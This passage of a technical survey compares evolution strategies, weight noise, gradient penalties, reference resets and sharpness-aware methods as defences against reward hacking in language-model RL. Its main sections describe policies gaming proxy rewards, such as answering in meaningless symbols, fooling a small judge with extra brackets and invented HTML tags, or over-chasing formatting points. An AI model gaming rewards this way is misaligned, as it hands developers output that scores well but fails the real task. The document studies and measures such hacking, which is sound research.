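$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,I)}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

A second-order expansion shows the effect of small noise. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Then

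$$J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx J(\theta) + \sigma\,\varepsilon^\top\nabla J(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon .$$

The entries of ε have mean zero, so the gradient term averages to zero. They are also independent with variance 1, so only the diagonal of H survives in the last term:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) \approx J(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At a maximum, none of these is positive, so the extra term is a penalty that grows with the sharpness of the maximum. Embedding noise led to a similar formula, but with curvature with respect to the inputs.

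Suppose a policy has a single weight and the reward has two Gaussian peaks, far apart. A peak of height A and width w has an average reward of exactly

$$A\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

at its centre. With noise of 0.1, the lower but broader peak wins easily:

| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Width | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average reward under noise of 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
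| Second-order estimate | −1.00 | 0.78 |

The expansion is accurate for the broad peak but useless for the narrow one, because the noise is wider than the narrow peak. The two averages are equal at a noise level of about 0.038, and below that level the narrow peak has the higher average.

With many weights, the narrowest direction matters less than the total curvature. If the broad peak has a width of 0.5 in each of 100 directions, its average falls to 0.11, while a peak of height 1.0 that is narrow in one direction and flat in the other 99 still averages 0.45.

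These formulas don't include the true reward. If the narrow peak is an exploit, noise steers training away from it. But the narrow peak could instead be a policy that solves problems by long calculations, which small changes to the weights easily disrupt, and the broad peak could be a policy that puts wrong answers in a neat box. In that case, adding noise of 0.1 changes the best policy from the one that solves the problems to the exploit. Dropout in the policy carries the same risk.

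### Evolution strategies for language models

The averaged reward has a convenient gradient:

$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

One can therefore estimate it by scoring randomly perturbed copies of a model, without backpropagation. Methods that do this belong to a family called evolution strategies (ES), which dates from the 1970s. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

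1. Make N = 30 copies of the model and add different Gaussian noise to each, with σ = 0.001.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its likeliest next token, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving scores Zₙ.
4. Move the original weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \alpha = 0.0005.$$

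The program stores only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise when needed, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

A population of 30 is surprisingly small, since earlier work used 10,000 or more copies of far smaller networks. Even if the gradient accounts for all the differences in reward between the copies, an update moves the weights by only about α along the gradient and by about α√(d/N) in random directions, where d is the number of weights and N is the population size. For a model with 3 billion weights and a population of 30, the random movement is about 10,000 times as large as the movement along the gradient. The method can work only because nearly all of these random directions leave the reward almost unchanged.

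Larger models seem to need fewer copies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on GSM8K. After 300 updates, 16 copies did almost as well as 64 for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 32.

Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000, giving every method the same number of training evaluations. ES used one group of settings throughout, while PPO and GRPO each got the best of four for every model. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

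| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (30 responses per group) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
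| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

An independent comparison did not reproduce this advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same ES code with GRPO from a widely used library, on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES, while the small Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. These are peak scores during training, so they are not exactly comparable with those in the table. Still, the Qwen model's GRPO score was only about 15% in the original comparison, which suggests that the original GRPO baseline was weak.

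The version Qiu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 adds several mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of puzzle. They describe ES as competitive with strong reinforcement learning baselines on the mathematics benchmarks, a more modest result than the one on Countdown.

### Rewarding short answers

The evidence on reward hacking comes from a separate experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward for a response y depended only on its length in characters and that of the shortest correct answer s:

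$$R = -\,\big|\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\big| .$$

The training set had two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, for which the shortest correct answer is "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the answer. The test set had eight similar prompts, such as asking for the capital of France or the number of days in a week, with 20 sampled responses to each. The reward is clearly a proxy, because any single character earns as much as "8".

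GRPO ran with no KL penalty and with ten penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 1. ES had no KL penalty, and ran at three noise levels with the step size α always set to half of σ. Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and Qiu and colleagues repeated every run with four random seeds. They then kept the settings with an average reward above 0.85. (The published rewards are positive, so they are on a different scale from the formula, with the best responses near 1.)

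| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO, coefficient 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, coefficient 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None seen |
| GRPO, coefficient 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None seen |
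| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None seen |

With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues exclude these runs from their averages and do not say how many there were. ES never showed this behaviour, reached similar rewards and varied much less between seeds. Lowering GRPO's learning rate did not fix the problem, because its responses then mostly stayed about as long as the original model's.

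ES clearly did better here, but the experiment is small, with only eight runs across the two ES settings in the table. If 30% of ES runs led to reward hacking, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in eight runs. A slightly stronger KL penalty also stopped the visible hacking under GRPO, so the practical advantage of ES is that it needed no penalty.

The experiment also lacks a gold reward. Qiu and colleagues looked for nonsense and used KL divergence as a stand-in for the model's ability to answer questions, but did not report how many answers were right. A model that replied "7" to 3 + 5 would have earned full reward without looking like a hack. A lower KL divergence is not enough to show that the model kept its ability to answer questions, because Gao and colleagues found that different optimisers reach the same proxy reward at very different KL divergences.

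### Why evolution strategies might hack less

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises a distribution of solutions, whereas reinforcement learning optimises a single one. They argue that an isolated exploit usually has poor solutions around it, so its average reward is low. A 2018 experiment they cite gives some support to the claim about ES. Lehman and colleagues trained a network of about 167,000 weights, and the ES solutions tolerated changes to the weights better than those from an ordinary gradient estimate. But Qiu and colleagues assume that exploits are isolated. A model that answers every question with the same symbol has nothing to calculate, so it might tolerate noise very well.

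They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on broad peaks. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance, which the reward then reinforces. In ES, each copy of the model always picks its most likely token, so a symbol can be rewarded only if the noise makes it some copy's most likely token. This is much less likely to happen by accident. If this is right, ES avoids the exploit because it never produces it, and would not protect against an exploit that the original model already produces often.

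The short-answer experiment cannot separate these explanations. Varying the noise might have done so, but the step size changed with it. A more direct test would be to take a GRPO model that has learned to answer in symbols, add noise of 0.001 or 0.0015 to its weights, and see whether its reward falls. If the reward doesn't fall, averaging over that noise could not have ruled out the exploit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for their related hypothesis that weight noise smooths out a jagged reward.

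ES would also treat the reward for boxing an answer differently from GRPO. GRPO rescales rewards separately for each question, so it can give a box as much credit as a right answer. ES averages each copy's reward over all the questions before rescaling. If a right answer earns 1 and a box earns 0.1, a copy with ten more boxes per hundred questions gets the same credit as a copy with one more right answer, as the developer intended. ES can still over-reward boxing if all copies are equally inaccurate, because the rescaling then magnifies any remaining differences in formatting.

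### Random drift and forgetting

The long random movements in ES can reduce accuracy on tasks outside the training. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

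Members of the group that developed the method accept that this happens but dispute the cause. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, attribute it to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the training task. After T iterations, the expected squared distance from such a walk is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}.$$

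With Qiu and colleagues' settings, a typical weight drifts by α√(T/N), or about 0.002 after 500 iterations, which is twice the size of the noise that ES adds to each copy. This random drift continues after learning has finished because the rescaling in step 3 turns even tiny differences in reward into full-sized scores.

If this account is right, larger populations should reduce forgetting. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown, measuring six other tasks. They also tried pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update, which they call anchored weight decay:

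| Method | Change on Countdown (points) | Average change on six other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ES, population of 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, population of 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, population of 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, population of 30, with squared-distance decay | +43.8 | −1.0 |

The forgetting varied a lot between runs, and accuracy on some tasks fell and then recovered. GRPO also caused considerable forgetting when the training task was logical reasoning.

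Ba and colleagues, who are independent of both groups, attribute the forgetting to overfitting on Abdi and colleagues' small training set. The weights of their own ES models moved more than 40 times as far as those of GRPO models, but the ES models generally kept their other abilities. However, Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples, and a larger population nearly eliminated the forgetting, which suggests that drift was the main cause in that setting. Another of Ba and colleagues' results fits the random-walk account. When they reset the smallest weight changes to zero, accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had undone a large majority of the changes.

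Drift also makes the low KL divergence in the short-answer experiment harder to interpret. Schweighofer and colleagues compared finished models and found that ES had moved the output distribution much less than GRPO on Countdown itself, but that ES with a population of 30 had moved it more than GRPO on other tasks. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence only on prompts like the training ones, where ES would look best.

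### Several attempts at each problem

The clearest benefit of ES so far is that it produces more varied solutions. Researchers measure this variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcement learning tends to raise pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) while lowering pass@k for large k, because the policy concentrates on a few kinds of solution.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), also from Qiu's group, compared ES with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning once the models had about two attempts at each problem. The paper also compared an ES version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a published reinforcement learning version on a set of olympiad problems. The ES version solved 56 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 15 that the original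 had solved. For the reinforcement learning version, the figures were 33 and 49. Across three benchmarks, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time on over a quarter of the problems that it could no longer solve after reinforcement learning.

Ba and colleagues found the same pattern with matched computation. Averaged over six tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K had these results:

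| | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| ES | 45.9 | 80.4 |

The gain was not universal. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES lowered average pass@1 slightly, from 60.1 to 59.6.

A varied policy is less likely to stop producing legitimate solutions when it finds an exploit, but these experiments used checkers that the researchers assumed were reliable. With a flawed checker, pass@k would be misleading. If a policy cannot solve a problem but the checker wrongly accepts its answer in 5% of attempts, it will still pass at least once in 32 attempts 81% of the time.

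### Weight noise for exploration only

Weight noise can leave the objective unchanged. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce PSN-RLVR, which adds weight noise to GRPO so that the policy tries different lines of reasoning. They argue that randomness in individual tokens can disrupt a long chain of reasoning, whereas a perturbed model follows one altered strategy from start to finish.

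The method adds Gaussian noise to the weights, generates responses with the noisy policy π̃, and updates the clean policy π. Mask replay solves the similar mismatch in dropout by keeping the same perturbation in both phases. Bai and colleagues instead multiply each token's contribution by

$$w_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\ C\right),$$

where the cap C prevents a few unlikely tokens from dominating the update. With exact weights for whole responses and no cap, the noise would disappear from the expected advantage:

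$$\sum_y \tilde\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}\,A(y) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,A(y).$$

PSN-RLVR therefore optimises the reward of the clean policy, not the average reward over nearby weights, and does not inherently favour broad peaks. To set the amount of noise, it samples two trial responses to each question from the clean policy. If the responses are unusually similar and the model is confident, the noise increases. Otherwise, it decreases. This slows training by about 8%.

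Bai and colleagues report higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO on several mathematics benchmarks, particularly when k is as large as 256. If the reward is flawed, better exploration may help the policy find legitimate solutions that it would have missed, but it may also lead the policy to exploits sooner, and the update reinforces both.

### Combining evolution strategies with sharpness-aware updates

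*ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen the preference for broad peaks. It first estimates the usual ES update but applies it in reverse, which moves the weights to a nearby point with a lower reward. It then draws a new population around that point, estimates a second update there, and applies this second update to the original weights. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a supervised learning method closely related to penalties on the gradient.

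Average accuracy on GSM8K across seven Qwen and Llama models rose from 70.1% before training to 76.0% with plain ES and 78.3% with both *ESSAM* and GRPO. *ESSAM* also had the best average on five of six less familiar benchmarks (five in mathematics, one in programming). It used about a tenth of GRPO's memory but often took around twice as long, because every iteration needs two populations. A faster variant with a smaller first population averaged 78.0%.

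These results suggest that seeking flatter solutions can improve generalisation when the reward is nearly right, as it was here (1 for a correct answer plus up to 0.1 for formatting). They also do not fit easily with the explanation for the short-answer experiment. Sun and colleagues say plain ES did worse because it tends to find sharp solutions, whereas Qiu's group credits ES with finding flat ones. Both could be partly right, since noise of 0.001 penalises only sharpness that shows at that scale, and a peak that is flat there may still be sharp under a larger disturbance.

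## Penalising large gradients during reward training

Developers can also seek flat regions by penalising the policy's gradient, without adding random noise to the weights. Ackermann and colleagues tested such a penalty against reward hacking, using learned reward models, rule-based rewards and a language model as judge. It beat a KL penalty in most of their experiments, by the widest margins when the reward came from a small judge model that policies could exploit. But their policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and the theory behind the penalty does not cover exploits at flat maxima.

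### Estimating the penalty from two gradients

The aim is to find a policy that scores well in a region where the proxy reward is accurate. Ideally, training would penalise the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own responses, but measuring that loss would require new preference labels throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient instead. If J(θ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights θ, they maximise

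$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The exact gradient of this penalty involves the Hessian, which has far too many entries to compute for a language model. Two ordinary gradients are enough for an estimate:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the training program computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, −J.
2. The program temporarily moves the weights to θ + εg₁, where the reward is slightly lower.
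3. It computes the gradient g₂ at that point, using the same responses.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them with the combined gradient

$$g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1).$$

The ratio (g₂ − g₁)/ε approximates the Hessian times g₁, which is half the gradient of ‖g₁‖². The γ in the update must therefore be twice the γ in the objective to give the same strength of penalty.

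All the experiments used ε = 0.001. Those on mathematics also used γ = 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the policy simply follows g₂. This is nearly the same as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+e).$$

SAM approximates the worst point by moving a distance ρ along the gradient of the loss, then updates the original weights with the gradient at that point. The main difference from the gradient penalty is that SAM's temporary step has a fixed length, while the penalty's step grows with the gradient.

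The penalty adds little to the training time because generating responses takes much longer than updating the weights. In the experiments on competition mathematics, generation took 7.4 seconds per step on average. The update took 60 milliseconds without the penalty and 150 with it, so the penalty made each step about 1% longer.

Reusing the responses for g₂ introduces a small bias, since the perturbed policy would have generated slightly different ones. Generating new responses would almost double the running time, and it performed worse in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and one seed. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the worse result to the extra randomness in the gradient.

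### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument has three steps, starting with the claim that penalising the gradient favours flat maxima. The reward can change between two nearby settings of the weights by at most the distance between them times the largest gradient norm on the line connecting them, so it is nearly constant in a region where the gradient stays small.

The two peaks from the discussion of weight noise show how this works. One had height 1.0 and width 0.05, the other height 0.8 and width 0.5. The gradient is zero at the top of both, so the penalty is zero there too. The difference is on the slopes:

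| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 12.1 | 0.97 |
| Penalty at that point, γ = 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.009 |
| Reward minus penalty at that point | −0.87 | 0.48 |

A gradient penalty surrounds a narrow reward peak with a barrier that a policy improving in small steps is unlikely to cross. Weight noise lowers the peak itself, but a gradient penalty does not, so a policy already at the top has no incentive to leave.

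The next step is to show that similar responses rarely get very different scores at flat maxima. The theory models a response as a point in a continuous space, which the policy draws from a Gaussian distribution. Small changes to the weights move its mean, so if the reward changes little under these weight changes, it also changes little when the responses shift slightly.

Suppose the average reward falls by at most c when the responses shift by up to D, and the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most b per unit of distance. The slope at the mean response is then no greater than

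$$G = \frac{c}{D} + \frac{bD}{2} + b\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert ,$$

where Z is a response's random deviation from the mean. Two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in score by more than K only if at least one of them is further from the mean than

$$r = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}-G\Big).$$

This happens with probability at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). A flatter maximum has a smaller c, which makes r larger and such pairs rarer.

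Finally, the argument assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that responses within a distance δ truly differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's responses form such a pair. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P .$$

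For example, if the true scores of similar responses differ by at most 0.1 points, but 10% of pairs are similar responses whose proxy scores differ by more than 2 points, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

### Why the argument is weaker for text

Language models choose discrete tokens, so a Gaussian distribution does not describe their responses. A suitable distance between two texts is also hard to define. If distance means difference in wording, the true reward is not smooth, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a distance based on meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations. They concede that one could still argue that in mathematics only one answer in one format deserves a reward, which would violate the smoothness assumption.

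Even for continuous responses, the connection with flatness is weaker than the formula for G suggests. If there is only one prompt and the weights can move the mean response in any direction, the slope of the average reward is zero at every exact maximum, however sharp. The bound therefore distinguishes flat maxima from sharp ones only if training has not quite reached the maximum or has to compromise between prompts.

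The most important gap is that errors can occur without sharp differences, although sharp differences imply errors. Suppose a judge gives 2 extra points for a tidy layout, and the policy always writes tidy responses. Small changes to the weights leave the layout intact, so the exploit lies at a flat maximum. Similarly, a formatting reward that every response earns contributes nothing to the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy has flat but wrong maxima, the penalty could even cause reward hacking, which the gradient norm would not reveal. They did not observe this in their experiments.

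### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first tested their theory with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets because the KL term can come to dominate the loss during a long run and shrink the policy's updates. At each reset, it copies a recent policy into the reference and restarts the optimiser. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets also help because gradient descent tends to drift towards flatter regions on its own late in training, after the reward has levelled off, and a reset lets the policy resume learning from there.

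They tested this on the summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both labelling the preferences and judging the results. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summaries to the reference summaries:

| Model | Supervised training only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
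| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets also beat the larger one without them.

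These gains are surprising because, in theory, resets only weaken the KL penalty. Each period multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so if every period reaches its optimum, k periods give

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the same KL-optimal policy as with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. The proxy reward roughly matched this prediction. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.06. The gold reward, however, was significantly higher with resets.

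Ackermann and colleagues compared gold scores at different KL divergences from the initial model, and no constant KL coefficient matched the resets. Gradually lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets. Resets therefore did more than change how far the policy moved, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did only that.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm rose after each reset and later fell. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss fell with it, as did the sharpness of the maximum, which Ackermann and colleagues estimated from 32 random changes to the weights. All three also depend on how long training has continued since the last reset, so the correlation does not establish that flatness makes the reward more accurate. For the run with a gradually weaker penalty,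 Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help by keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous period, which would not require any preference for flat regions.

The explicit gradient penalty gives better evidence for the link with accuracy. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a stronger penalty led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses. With a strong enough penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets. This could partly be because later response pairs were easier to compare.

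The gradient penalty may not be the best choice for summarisation. In single-seed tests with the smaller Pythia model, its best result was 58.4%, below the 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty in the main comparison. The two results may come from different training lengths, so comparing them is approximate.

Resets made little difference to DPO in these results, while the gains under GRPO were much larger. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model whose sharp maxima a policy could exploit. The reset method comes from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), which updates the reference model either by copying the current policy or by gradually merging the two models' weights.

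### Replacing the KL penalty under a learned reward

The main RLHF experiments used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano chose between pairs of responses to provide the training data for the reward models. It also compared the final policies' responses with reference responses, with these win rates:

| Regulariser | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
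| Supervised model, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, without KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues tuned the regularisers and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. The table therefore compares policies near their best, so the gradient penalty did more than prevent a late decline. GPT-4.1-Nano provided both the labels and the final judgments, so the experiment can detect where a reward model departs from GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, but not where those preferences are wrong.

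The 6.4-point advantage over the KL penalty at 3 billion parameters comes from a single training pipeline. At 1.5 billion, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including the supervised stage and the training of the reward model:

| Regulariser | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

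The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty every time, by a fairly consistent 1.6 to 3.2 points, though the differences between pipelines were much larger than those between regularisers. Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model.

The gradient penalty worked best with a higher learning rate than the other methods, and its runs reached their stopping points sooner than those with a KL penalty, so its advantage does not seem to come from slower learning. In MetaMorph, by contrast, dropout seemed to help mainly by preventing overly large updates.

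### Fooling a small judge

The clearest test of reward hacking used the grade-school questions in GSM8K. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and formatting earned up to 3: half a point for giving an integer, 1 for following the layout exactly, 1 for following it when spacing was ignored, and half a point for using the right tags. A wrong integer in the right format could therefore earn 3 of the 5 points.

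In one set of runs, a rule checked whether the answer was right. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model judged correctness, with the right answer in its prompt. It gave a score from 1 to 5, which the training program rescaled to a maximum of 2 points, and the formatting rewards stayed the same. Testing both sets of policies on actual accuracy shows how much each regulariser limits the damage from the less reliable reward:

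| Policy and regulariser | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the judge | Loss from using the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, none | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 31.4 |
| 0.5B, KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 20.0 |
| 0.5B, gradient penalty | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 15.2 |
| 1.5B, none | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 |
| 1.5B, KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 |
| 1.5B, gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 |

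The gradient penalty improved accuracy under both rewards, but more under the judge, which narrowed the gap between them. Better learning overall could explain the higher accuracy, but the smaller gap suggests that the penalty also made the judge harder to exploit. Some of the remaining gap may come from the judge's ordinary mistakes rather than exploitation.

The larger policy was 37.5% accurate before training, so training against the judge without regularisation removed nearly all its ability to get answers marked correct on this test. Ackermann and colleagues observed the smaller unregularised policy adding unnecessary brackets and inventing new HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply while actual accuracy peaked early, then fell. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it might be a warning sign of such exploits.

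The results for the smaller policy are averages over three seeds, but those for the larger one come from single runs. The KL baseline could also be improved. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty's strength for these experiments, and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. This was probably too high for the smaller policy with the rule-based reward, where it lowered accuracy by 8 points. They also tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and for training without regularisation, but not for the KL penalty.

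A better judge is an alternative to a better regulariser. The smaller policy did about as well with the gradient penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. Training took 84 minutes with the penalty and the smaller judge, and 88 minutes with the larger judge alone, so in this setup the time saved by using a smaller judge could offset the time added by the penalty.

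At ICML 2026, the paper was titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*. The current version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which is more accurate because a gap between judge and rule remains.

### Formatting and difficult questions

The runs with a rule-based reward resemble the boxed-answer example. For the smaller policy on GSM8K, the gradient penalty slightly lowered the formatting reward but raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%. Ackermann and colleagues count it as reward hacking when a policy concentrates too much on formatting because those points are easier to earn, even if the policy could not exploit either reward alone. The penalty may help because formatting is easy to change and so produces large gradients early in training, which the penalty limits.

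They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, where overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. They then grouped the test questions according to the original model's accuracy on questions of the same subject and level:

| Original accuracy | No regularisation, step 250 | No regularisation, step 1,000 | Gradient penalty, step 250 | Gradient penalty, step 1,000 |
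|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the unregularised policy hacked the reward by concentrating on easy questions. The figures support this only weakly. Accuracy fell on the hardest questions, but it fell most in the second-easiest group, and only the easiest group improved. A general loss of accuracy on new questions would produce much the same pattern. The penalty clearly helped in this run, but it may have done so by reducing overfitting to the training questions or attention to formatting.

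### Sharpness-aware methods for reasoning and preferences

Several related papers seek flatter solutions during reward or preference training but measure only task performance. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) combines SAM with GRPO and two of its variants to keep the policy from concentrating on a few common solutions. Its analysis shows that SAM can slow the growth of the probability gap between common and rare correct responses.

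With SAM added to GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while pass@1 fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the confidence intervals overlap. The trade-off was clearer in programming, where pass@256 rose from 85.6% to 89.6% but pass@1 fell from 56.7% to 54.5%. Using SAM only on some steps added almost nothing to training time.

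Kim and colleagues also checked that the method found a flatter solution. Adding random noise of 0.001 to the weights raised the training loss by 0.44 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.06 after their method. But they did not test for reward hacking. Their analysis counts a response as correct whenever the checker accepts it, so with a flawed checker the method might preserve rare exploits as well as rare correct solutions.

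Another approach reduces large gradients by giving less weight to low-probability tokens. The gradient of a token's log probability tends to be larger when the token is less likely, so a few unlikely tokens can dominate an update. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) multiply each token's probability ratio by a weight that rises with the model's confidence.

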